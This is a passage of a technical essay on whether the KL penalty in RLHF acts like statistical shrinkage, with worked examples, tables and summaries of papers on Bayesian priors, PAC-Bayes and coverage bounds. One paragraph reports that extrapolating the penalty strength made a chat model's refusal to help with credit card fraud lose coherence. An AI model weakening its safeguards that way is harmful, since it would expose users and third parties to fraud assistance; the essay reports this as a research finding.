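The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the log probabilities of typical responses are to changes in the weights. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence changes only higher-order terms, so the direction of the divergence makes almost no difference when the weights change only slightly.

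For a yes-or-no policy whose only weight is its log-odds, the approximation is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. At a probability of 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25. Moving to 0.55 changes the log-odds by 0.20, and the formula gives 0.0050 nats, which matches the exact value to that precision. Moving to 0.9 changes the log-odds by 2.2, and the formula gives 0.60 nats, while the exact values from the opening section were 0.37 and 0.51. A policy that diverges by 10 nats per response, the amount Ziegler and colleagues allowed for one task, may be well outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

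Within that range, replacing $\alpha$ by $\beta F$ in the earlier derivation gives

$$w - w^0 = (H + \beta F)^{-1} H\, (w^* - w^0),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss. This is a generalised ridge estimator. It shrinks a change in the weights according to how much the change alters the model's outputs, and a swap of hidden units costs nothing once the outputs are the same.

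Li and colleagues also tried weighting the penalty by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Accuracy on the new tasks was never higher than with the plain penalty and at most 0.4 points lower. The losses on the old tasks shrank a little further, from 5.3 to 4.9 points for MIT Indoors. In these experiments, weighting parameters by their effect on outputs helped the network keep its old abilities but did not improve its estimate of the new task.

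The approximation also needs a finite raw estimate $w^*$. Supervised training on noisy labels often has one, but maximising an estimated reward usually does not. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimated reward, and a network can only approach this policy as its output scores grow without limit. For reward maximisation, the raw estimate is therefore the greedy choice of response.

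### Log-odds and the noise in the reward

The formula for the tilted policy is exact for moves of any size. It adds the gap between two responses' estimated rewards, divided by $\beta$, to their log-odds under the reference. If the estimated gap has a standard deviation of $s$ over repeated datasets, the log-odds have a standard deviation of $s/\beta$, which can be very large when $\beta$ is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ by 0.1 in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, the better-scored response becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. An error of 0.01 in that gap would change the odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

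Raising $\beta$ moves the log-odds in a straight line toward the reference. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). Let $\pi_{\beta_0}$ be the tilted policy at some small strength $\beta_0$. For any larger $\beta$,

$$\log \pi_\beta(y) = (1-c) \log \pi_{\beta_0}(y) + c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{constant}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}.$$

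Apart from the constant that renormalises the probabilities, this is the shrinkage formula. In the three-response example from the opening section, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 5 gives $c = 0.9$. The log-odds of response C against A are −2.64 under the reference and 3.36 under the weakly held policy. Under the strongly held policy they are −2.04, a tenth of the way from the first value to the second.

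Liu and colleagues use the formula to mix the next-token scores of the reference and one fine-tuned model, which lets them try different penalty strengths without retraining. Mixing token by token only approximates the formula for whole responses, but in their experiments the mixture behaved much like a model retrained at the corresponding $\beta$. When they extrapolated to a tenth of the original $\beta$, a chat model's refusal to help with credit card fraud began to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators and also finds interpolation more stable than extrapolation.

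The formula also shows that tilting with $\beta$ is the same as multiplying every estimated reward by $\beta_0/\beta$ and then tilting with $\beta_0$. So a stronger penalty shrinks the estimated rewards of all responses to a prompt toward a common value by the same fraction. This scales down true differences along with the noise, which leaves the ratio between them and the ranking of the responses by reward unchanged.

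Statistical shrinkage of rewards often does more than this. *SAGE* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate prompts, uses the empirical Bayes formula to pull each prompt's measured gain toward the average gain, keeping a smaller fraction of the difference when the measurement is noisier. A prompt with a high but very noisy score can then drop below one with a lower, well-measured score. If all measurements are equally noisy, the formula keeps the same fraction for each, so the same prompt stays first. The shrinkage still corrects the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest measurement to overstate the true value.

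Estimating values accurately and selecting the best units are different goals. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) shows that when the aim is to select a group of units with the highest total value, the value lost through wrong selections shrinks faster than the estimation error, because many errors do not change the selection.

### Expected reward is linear in the policy

The main objection to the analogy concerns the loss. A policy's expected true reward is

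$$V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that training produces from one random set of preference data. Averaging over all such datasets gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)] = V(\mathbb{E}[\hat\pi]),$$

so only the average policy matters. Suppose one procedure yields a perfect policy from 84% of datasets and a useless one from the rest, while another always yields a policy that gives the right response 84% of the time. They have the same expected reward. Under squared error the steadier procedure would win, because variance is part of the risk. Here there is no variance term, so lower variance is not itself a gain.

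**Example A.** A prompt has two responses, worth 1 and 0, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. The estimated gap between them is the true gap of 1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy choice is right whenever the noise is above −1, which happens 84% of the time. The tilted policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the better response a probability of $\sigma(1 + \text{noise})$, which averages 0.70.

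| Policy | Average reward | Standard deviation over datasets | Average squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Tilted, β = 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

At $\beta = 1$, the pull toward the reference halves the standard deviation but lowers the average reward. Any $\beta$ above zero does worse than greedy here, because a uniform reference contains no information about which response is better and the tilted policy sometimes gives the response that looks worse.

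The last column tells a different story. It averages the square of the shortfall from 1, the best possible reward. The row for $\beta = 0.41$ is a rule from economics that Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, derived for a planner who has to decide what share of a population gets a new treatment. If the planner cares about the average shortfall, called regret, rules that treat everyone or no one are enough. If the planner cares about the average squared regret, many of these rules are inadmissible, meaning that some fractional rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. With normal noise of known variance, the rule with the smallest worst-case squared regret treats a share

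$$\frac{e^{2.46\,\bar y}}{1 + e^{2.46\,\bar y}}$$

of the population, where $\bar y$ is the measured effect in units of its standard error. This is exactly a tilted policy with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1/2.46 \approx 0.41$.

The usual argument for shrinkage applies if the loss penalises variance. Kitagawa and colleagues show that average squared regret is the squared average regret plus the variance of the outcome, the same decomposition as for squared error. A developer might well care about this variance, because training uses one reward model for every prompt, and if its errors are correlated across prompts, they do not average out in the released model. But this is a reason to accept a lower expected reward for a more predictable result. It does not show that the penalty raises expected reward, which is what the penalised objective is usually supposed to do.

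A more informative reference can raise what the tilted policy earns. If the reference in Example A instead gives probability 0.8 to the better response on 80% of prompts and 0.2 on the others, sampling from the reference alone earns 0.68 on average. The tilted policy earns 0.79 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.86 with $\beta = 0.2$, compared with 0.84 for the greedy choice, which ignores the reference. Always choosing the more probable response under the tilted policy with $\beta = 0.5$ would earn 0.89. The reference improves the results by adding information to the noisy reward, but the tilted policy's randomness reduces this improvement.

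### When the reference is thin where the estimates are noisy

The reference can also help by holding back responses with unreliable scores.

**Example B.** The reference produces one safe response with probability 0.99. Its true reward is 0, which the reward model estimates without error. There are also 100 rare responses, each with a probability of 0.0001 and a true reward of −1. Their estimated rewards have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

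Each rare response has a 16% chance of an estimate above zero. With 100 of them, at least one almost certainly beats the safe response, so the greedy choice earns about −1. Under the reference, the safe response is 9,900 times as likely as each rare one, so a rare response needs an estimated reward of $\beta \log 9900 = 9.2\beta$ to be as likely as the safe one under the tilted policy. At $\beta = 1$, that is more than ten standard deviations above the estimate's mean. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is only 1.9 standard deviations above, and at least one of the 100 reaches that threshold in 94% of datasets.

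| Policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Reference | −0.010 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | −0.006 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | −0.93 |
| Greedy | −1.00 |
| Tilted, β = 1, with a uniform reference | −0.98 |

With $\beta = 1$ the tilted policy beats both the greedy choice and the reference. The last row changes only the reference, which now gives all 101 responses equal probability, and nearly all of the benefit disappears. The penalty works in this example because the original reference gives little probability to the responses with noisy estimates, and those responses are in fact bad. If each rare response had a true reward of +1, the tilted policy would earn only about 0.04, while the greedy choice would earn 1.

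Researchers have studied almost the same situation in learning from a fixed dataset. In an example from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), the best option always gives a reward of ½ and makes up most of the data. The others give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an inferior option appears only once and happens to give 1, it has the highest average in the data. The paper proves that choosing the option with the highest average can fall short of the best option's expected reward by a constant amount, however large the dataset is, even when more than 90% of the data concern the best option.

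Their remedy is to subtract from each average a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of times option $a$ appears. The loss then falls roughly as one over the square root of the total sample size. If the best option makes up more than half of the data, it is simpler and more effective to ignore the rewards and choose the most frequent option, since the chance of error then falls exponentially with more data. This rule corresponds to an extremely strong pull toward a very good reference, and it fails when the best option is not the most common one.

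The KL penalty is similar to this remedy but not identical to it. A policy that always gives response $y$ incurs a penalty of $\beta \log (1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which depends on the reference probability and not on how much preference data there is. The two penalties rank responses similarly if the preference data came from the reference policy, because responses that policy rarely produces are then also rare in the data. If raters compared responses from other models, the reference probability is a worse guide to the noise.

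For language models, even a low reference probability is an imperfect sign that a response is unfamiliar to the reward model. Any long response has a tiny probability because many token probabilities are multiplied together, and a reward model can score an unseen response accurately if it resembles ones in its training data. The reward model's errors are also probably correlated, whereas the 100 errors in Example B are independent. Correlation could reduce the problem, because it leaves fewer separate chances of a lucky score, or worsen it, because one error can raise the scores of many similar bad responses.

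The protection in Example B also doesn't require the error to be random. Suppose the 100 errors were permanent flaws in the reward model that would recur with any new dataset. The same errors would produce the same tilted policy, with the same true reward. Under the checklist, they would count as bias in the raw estimate, and limiting the rare responses would still help as long as those responses were worse than the safe one. The penalty can therefore protect against more than sampling noise, but in that case it helps because the reference is safer, not because the pull toward it reduces variance.

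The two examples show that pulling a policy toward its reference can raise expected reward only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that the reference carries information about quality that the estimated reward lacks. The second is that the reward estimates are noisier for responses that are rare under the reference, and those responses are no better than the common ones. Treating the reference as a Bayesian prior makes the first condition more precise. When neither condition holds, as in the original Example A, the pull lowers expected reward.

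### A fixed strength resembles ridge

The last item on the checklist is a rule for setting the penalty's strength. A developer who fixes $\beta$ before training, like an analyst who fixes the ridge penalty, has no James–Stein guarantee. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to meet a divergence budget. This uses feedback from training, but only the model's distance from the pretrained one, whereas James–Stein compares the distance with the noise.

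In one respect, a fixed $\beta$ adapts even less than a fixed ridge penalty. Ridge adds its penalty to a sum of squared errors, which grows with every new observation, so a fixed penalty has less influence as data accumulate. The tilted policy divides the reward of a single response by $\beta$, so more preference data make the estimated reward more accurate but don't change its weight relative to the reference. Even a perfect reward model leaves the policy tilted by exactly $r/\beta$. How $\beta$ should change with the amount of data is a question for finite-sample theory.

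A strong pull toward the reference can reduce expected reward by only a limited amount, whereas the squared bias in ridge has no such limit. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a penalised objective of $r(y) - \beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The tilted policy maximises this objective, so it scores at least as high, and its expected reward is at least as high as its score because the penalty is never negative. If the reward is accurate, the tilted policy's expected reward is therefore at most $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ below that of any response $y$. This gap is small for a good response that the reference often produces, but it can be large for one that the reference rarely produces.

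According to Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, no rule that works from a fixed dataset can have a guarantee as strong as James–Stein's for this kind of choice. They compare three ways of choosing among options with different amounts of data: take the highest average, subtract an allowance for uncertainty first (pessimism), or add one first (optimism). All three have nearly the best possible worst-case loss. However, any method that performs optimally in some environment has a loss arbitrarily many times larger than necessary in another.

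In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did best when the well-sampled options included a good one, while optimism did best when the good options were poorly sampled. They still see a reason to favour pessimism when there are many options, because it requires only one good option among the well-sampled ones, whereas optimism requires good data on every option that is worse than some good one. A similar argument supports a KL penalty when the reference already produces some good responses. Unlike the case for James–Stein, however, this argument depends on which environments are likely.

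### Shrinking reward baselines is something else

Recent work on training language models explicitly uses James–Stein shrinkage, but applies it to a different quantity, the reward baseline. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the trainer usually generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, from each response's reward. The result determines how much to raise or lower the response's probability. A suitable baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average. But with only four or so responses per prompt, the average reward is a noisy estimate.

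Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull each prompt's average toward the average over the whole batch. The best fraction of the distance to move it is close to $v/(v + s)$, where $v$ is the noise in a single prompt's average and $s$ is the variance of the true averages across prompts. They estimate both from the batch, leaving out the response whose update they are computing, which keeps the update unbiased.

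This method meets the checklist far better than the KL penalty does. It has a raw estimate, the average reward for a prompt, and a true value that this average estimates. The target is the batch average, the loss is squared error, and the noise comes from the random choice of responses. The data determine the shrinkage fraction, which falls with more responses per prompt and as the policy becomes more deterministic during training. Rewards for right and wrong answers are not normally distributed, so the classical theorem does not apply directly, but the formula for the best fraction does not require normality.

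In four experiments, shrinkage reduced the variance of the policy gradient by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% compared with the same training algorithm without it. Zeng and colleagues report relative accuracy gains of 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics benchmarks with two small Qwen models. Lower variance is useful because noise in one training update affects where the next one starts. The method does not pull the policy toward a reference. It can run with or without a KL penalty, and it does not change the objective that training maximises.

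## The reference policy as a Bayesian prior

In the Bayesian reading of the James–Stein formula, the target is the centre of a prior distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the KL penalty a similar reading. They treat the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence, and their posterior is exactly the tilted policy. In statistics, a prior reduces error because it describes an unknown quantity that the data measure, and it is much less clear that a reference policy describes such a quantity.

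### The reward as evidence

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A more accurate reward would not prevent this, and they argue that even with a perfect reward, nobody would want a language model that can write only one text. They see value in keeping a whole distribution even for tasks such as translation, where the user needs a single answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is.

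To derive the penalty, they introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, which might mean that a response is inoffensive, and stipulate that

$$P(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)}.$$

This requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt achieves that whenever the rewards have an upper limit. With the reference as the prior over responses, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid O = 1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')}},$$

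which is the tilted policy with $\beta = 1$. For any other strength, one first replaces $r$ by $r/\beta$.

A network can usually only approximate this posterior. For any policy $\pi$ that covers the same responses as the reference, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log P(O = 1) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

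The right-hand side is the penalised objective, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound. Maximising it is called variational inference. The two sides differ by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so raising the objective moves the policy toward the posterior. In the three-response example from the opening section, subtracting 3 from each reward gives −3, −2 and 0. The left-hand side is then −2.13 and the objective is −2.60 at the reference policy, so training can raise the objective by at most 0.47 nats.

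The derivation comes from control as inference, a framework that *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out for agents in general. In that framework, the equivalence is exact if the environment is deterministic and variational if it is stochastic. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same identity to whole sequences of states to imitate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

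This view has the practical advantage of separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If the goal is never to swear, for example, one can sample from the reference policy and discard every response that contains a curse. The remaining responses are exact samples from the posterior, obtained without any training. Korbak and colleagues also point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence penalty, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. This is a good argument that the penalty preserves a distribution, but not that it corrects errors in the reward.

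### Uncertainty about responses and about hypotheses

In the baseball example, the prior described each player's true batting average, which more at-bats would reveal. A reference policy describes how likely each text is to follow a prompt. It may well assign a probability near one half to the misconception held by half of all people, however clear the evidence against it.

**Example C.** One of two responses, A and B, is better by a reward of 1, so each rater prefers the better one 73% of the time. Before anyone votes, A has a 20% chance of being better, and the reference policy also gives A a probability of 0.2. In fact, A is better. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $e$, and each vote for B divides them by $e$. The tilted policy instead uses the estimated reward gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A votes to B votes.

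| Votes for A and B | Belief that A is better | Tilted policy's probability of A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 73 and 27 | above 0.999 | 0.40 |
| 731 and 269 | above 0.999 | 0.40 |

The belief approaches certainty, while the tilted policy stays at 0.40 because more votes only confirm that the gap is 1. A smaller $\beta$ would give A a higher final probability, but with any fixed $\beta$ the reference still affects the policy no matter how many people vote.

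*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) makes a related criticism of control as inference. In a ten-action version of its example, one action has a reward of 1, eight have slightly smaller rewards, and the last has a reward of either 2 or −2 with equal probability. The last action has a 50% chance of being the best. The exponential formula uses only its average reward of 0, so with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference it gives the action a probability of about 0.04, the same as it would give an action whose reward was always 0. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls posteriors of this kind invalid, and *EUBRL* (2025) adds a separate variable for uncertainty.

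These papers are mainly about exploration, where an agent can try an action of uncertain value once and remember the result. A developer who optimises against a frozen reward model collects no new ratings, so ignoring uncertainty does less harm, and for a single choice only the average reward matters. Still, the probability that the tilted policy assigns to a response is not in general the probability that the response is the best.

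### When a reward is a log-likelihood

Sometimes the stipulation about $O$ is true. Suppose a classifier estimates that responses A, B and C are inoffensive with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and that the reference policy generates them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy gives them probabilities 0.34, 0.55 and 0.11, which are the correct probabilities given that the response is inoffensive. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's probability falls below one in a million, because the classifier's single verdict is counted as if ten independent classifiers had agreed on it.

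In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) want fine-tuning to produce a predictive model conditioned on a known fact. They therefore suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They warn that many rewards correspond to no clear fact. Rewarding a model for images that people rate as beautiful, for example, might condition it on a more beautiful world, on one rater's taste, or on an author who wants that rater's approval. They also describe training without a penalty as an "infinite update", in which the reward counts as absolute truth.

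Rewards learned from comparisons fall in between. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(a) - r(b)}$ is the odds that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy multiplies the reference's odds by the rater's odds, which has a clear meaning. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a 73% preference multiplies the reference's odds by 22,000, and nothing in the preference model justifies that factor.

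### Tempered posteriors

Statisticians often use a loss in place of a likelihood. In generalised Bayesian inference, they multiply the prior over an unknown parameter $\theta$ by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}(\theta)}$ and renormalise. The result is called a tempered or Gibbs posterior, and $\eta$ is its learning rate. According to *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020), Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showed in 2016 that updates of this form are coherent for general losses, under a restrictive definition of coherence. So the lack of a likelihood does not by itself rule out the Bayesian reading of the penalty, in which the negative reward is the loss and $1/\beta$ is the learning rate.

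The learning rate still needs a justification. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) notes that the scale of a loss is arbitrary, so the learning rate has to determine how much the loss counts against the prior. Several methods set the rate from data, for example by checking how often the resulting intervals contain the true value. In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), one of these methods tended to choose too high a rate, which made the intervals too narrow. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

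A more serious difference is that an estimated reward does not grow with the dataset. The usual loss in generalised Bayes, as in ridge regression, is a sum over observations, so it eventually outweighs the prior even if $\eta$ is fixed. Suppose a developer splits the preference data in half and fits reward models $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the two halves. A Bayesian can update on the first half and then use the posterior as the prior for the second. Doing this with the tilted policy multiplies the reference by $e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$. A single reward model trained on all the data would estimate roughly the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, so training once with the same $\beta$ tilts the reference only half as far. To make the two procedures match, the developer would have to halve $\beta$ whenever the data doubled.

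### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory also uses a KL divergence from a prior, and its guarantees hold even if the prior is wrong. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, such as one setting of a network's weights. Let $L(h)$ be its true average loss, between 0 and 1, and $\hat L(h)$ its average loss on $n$ independent observations. Choose a prior $P$ over hypotheses and a number $\lambda > 0$ before seeing the data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves that with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, every distribution $Q$ over hypotheses satisfies

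$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[L(h)] \leq \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[\hat L(h)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The $Q$ that minimises the right-hand side is proportional to $P(h)\, e^{-\lambda \hat L(h)}$, by the same algebra that produces the tilted policy. Here $1/\lambda$ takes the place of $\beta$ as the weight on the divergence, and at the best $\lambda$ this weight falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. For example, with 100 hypotheses, a uniform prior and 95% confidence, the bound is tightest at $\lambda \approx 247$ for 1,000 observations and at $\lambda \approx 2{,}466$ for 100,000. The pull towards the prior improves the bound when the prior puts more weight on good hypotheses. With a finite set of hypotheses and a uniform prior, Alquier obtains the same bound for simply choosing the hypothesis with the lowest observed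 loss.

This bound would apply directly to the KL penalty if the hypotheses were responses. That would require a single prompt, a fixed list of responses, and raters who each scored every response. Real preference data cover many prompts and only a few of the possible responses to each, so the relevant hypotheses are policies or reward functions.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that contains both kinds of divergence. The penalty toward the reference policy is part of the objective whose value they want to estimate. The divergence over hypotheses appears in the sampling error, which is at most

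$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log(8/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses per prompt, $1 - \delta$ is the confidence level and $\tau$ is a cap on the log ratio between policy and reference. Suppose a developer picks the best of 20 checkpoints that were fixed in advance. With a uniform prior over them, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, however far each checkpoint's outputs are from the reference. A larger $\beta$ even loosens this part of the bound, because the trainer has to estimate the penalty from samples too.

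The reference matters more for the error in the reward model, which using more prompts or responses does not remove. Tang and colleagues bound this error by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the three-response example, if the preference data came from the reference, this factor is 1.02 for the policy with $\beta = 5$ and 4.0 with $\beta = 0.5$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region, and this bound supports the second description.

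### Web text as a prior for an imperfect reward

In a forum discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, one reader called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and thought it would be better to describe what people want more accurately and then optimise for that. Korbak replied, in comments collected under *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences. If so, learning to adjust it would be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, and the reward model would need to be accurate only on text similar to web text. Korbak added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly and should still have some prior.

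This reply assumes that the reference contains information about quality that the reward lacks, and that the reward is less reliable far from the reference. Both conditions, discussed in the previous section, are plausible, but Korbak offered them only as possibilities, and neither follows from Bayes' rule. Korbak also traced the disagreement to what people want from a language model. Someone who wants a decision-maker has only instrumental reasons to stay near web text, while someone who wants a conversational knowledge base may value closeness to human knowledge for its own sake. In the second case, staying close to the reference is part of the goal, rather than a way to reduce estimation error.

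### Assumptions behind a statistical justification

The version of Example A with an informative reference shows what a full Bayesian justification would look like. The true reward gap between the two responses is 1 or −1, and the response that the reference gives probability 0.8 is better on 80% of prompts. If the measured gap $x$ has normal noise with variance $s^2$, the log-likelihood ratio is $2x/s^2$, so the posterior log-odds match those of the tilted policy when $\beta = s^2/2$. For $s^2 = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.5. Four times as much data would reduce $s^2$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0.125. With $s^2 = 1$, always taking the more probable response gives an average reward of 0.89, but sampling from the same posterior gives only 0.84, about the same as ignoring the reference.

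The formula for the tilted policy is exact for any reference, reward and $\beta$. Justifying it as a way to reduce statistical error requires further assumptions:

1. The reference's probabilities match the chance that each response is the best one. Pretraining matches how often text occurs, which may be quite different.
2. The estimated reward divided by $\beta$ behaves like a log-likelihood, so that $\beta$ reflects the noise in the reward. A developer who copies $\beta$ from an earlier project has no particular reason to expect this.
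3. The penalty weakens as preference data accumulate. If the errors are independent, $\beta$ should fall in proportion to one over the number of observations.
4. The reward adds evidence that the reference does not already contain. Developers often build the reward model from the same pretrained network, so the two may share mistakes, and multiplying them would count those mistakes twice.
5. The user takes the most probable response, or has a separate reason to prefer random samples, such as a need for variety.

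## How penalty strength and data size trade off in theory

Learning theory gives bounds on how far a policy trained with a penalty can fall short of a good one, without treating the reference as a Bayesian prior. These bounds depend on the penalty strength, the amount of preference data and how well the data represent the good policy's responses. One of them contains a trade-off in $\beta$ that closely resembles the bias-variance trade-off in ridge regression.

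### Coverage and the transfer of reward error

Suppose that the responses in the preference data come from the reference policy, as theorists usually assume. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 for the reference and is larger for every other policy, so a low coefficient means good coverage. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a coefficient of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

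The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square value on responses from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right] \leq \varepsilon \sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

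The bound of Tang and colleagues multiplies the reward model's error by $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. Up to a constant factor, $C(\pi) - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference. Limiting this divergence therefore limits how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Suppose the reference gives some response once in a million times, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats, well within Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat budget. But the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so the average error could be 100 times $\varepsilon$.

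A learner that simply maximises the estimated reward may choose the policy whose reward is most overestimated. Its guarantees depend on the largest coefficient among all the policies it could choose, a requirement known as all-policy coverage. A pessimistic learner first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward, as in the remedy of Rashidinejad and colleagues. Its guarantee can depend only on the coefficient of the good policy it is trying to match, which is known as single-policy coverage. This requirement is much milder, because a reference that sometimes gives good responses can meet it without often giving every possible response.

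### A bound with a bias term and a noise term

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence as the penalty. Their main theorem has a short proof in a simplified setting. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ its expected estimated reward, and let the trained policy $\hat\pi$ maximise $\hat V(\pi) - \beta C(\pi)$. For any other policy $\bar\pi$,

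$$V(\bar\pi) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\bar\pi) - \hat V(\bar\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\bar\pi) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)}$, by the inequality above. The second is at most $\beta C(\bar\pi) - \beta C(\hat\pi)$, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised objective. The third is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$, which could be very large if training moves far from the data. However, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \beta C(\hat\pi)$ can never exceed $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however large $C(\hat\pi)$ is. The total is therefore at most

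$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)} + \beta\, C(\bar\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

If the reward model can represent the true reward, then with $n$ comparisons $\varepsilon^2$ is at most a constant divided by $n$. The theorem has the same three terms with different constants.

The second term grows with $\beta$ and the third falls with it. Their sum is smallest at $\beta = \varepsilon / (2\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)})$, where the whole bound equals $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)}$. This minimum bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)/n}$, so four times as much data halves both the bound and the best $\beta$. The next table compares errors of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ when $C(\bar\pi) = 4$.

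| β | Second term | Bound, ε = 0.02 | Bound, ε = 0.01 (four times the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.242 | 0.072 |
| 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.221 |

A developer who keeps $\beta$ at 0.05 gains almost nothing from the extra data, because most of the bound comes from the penalty itself.

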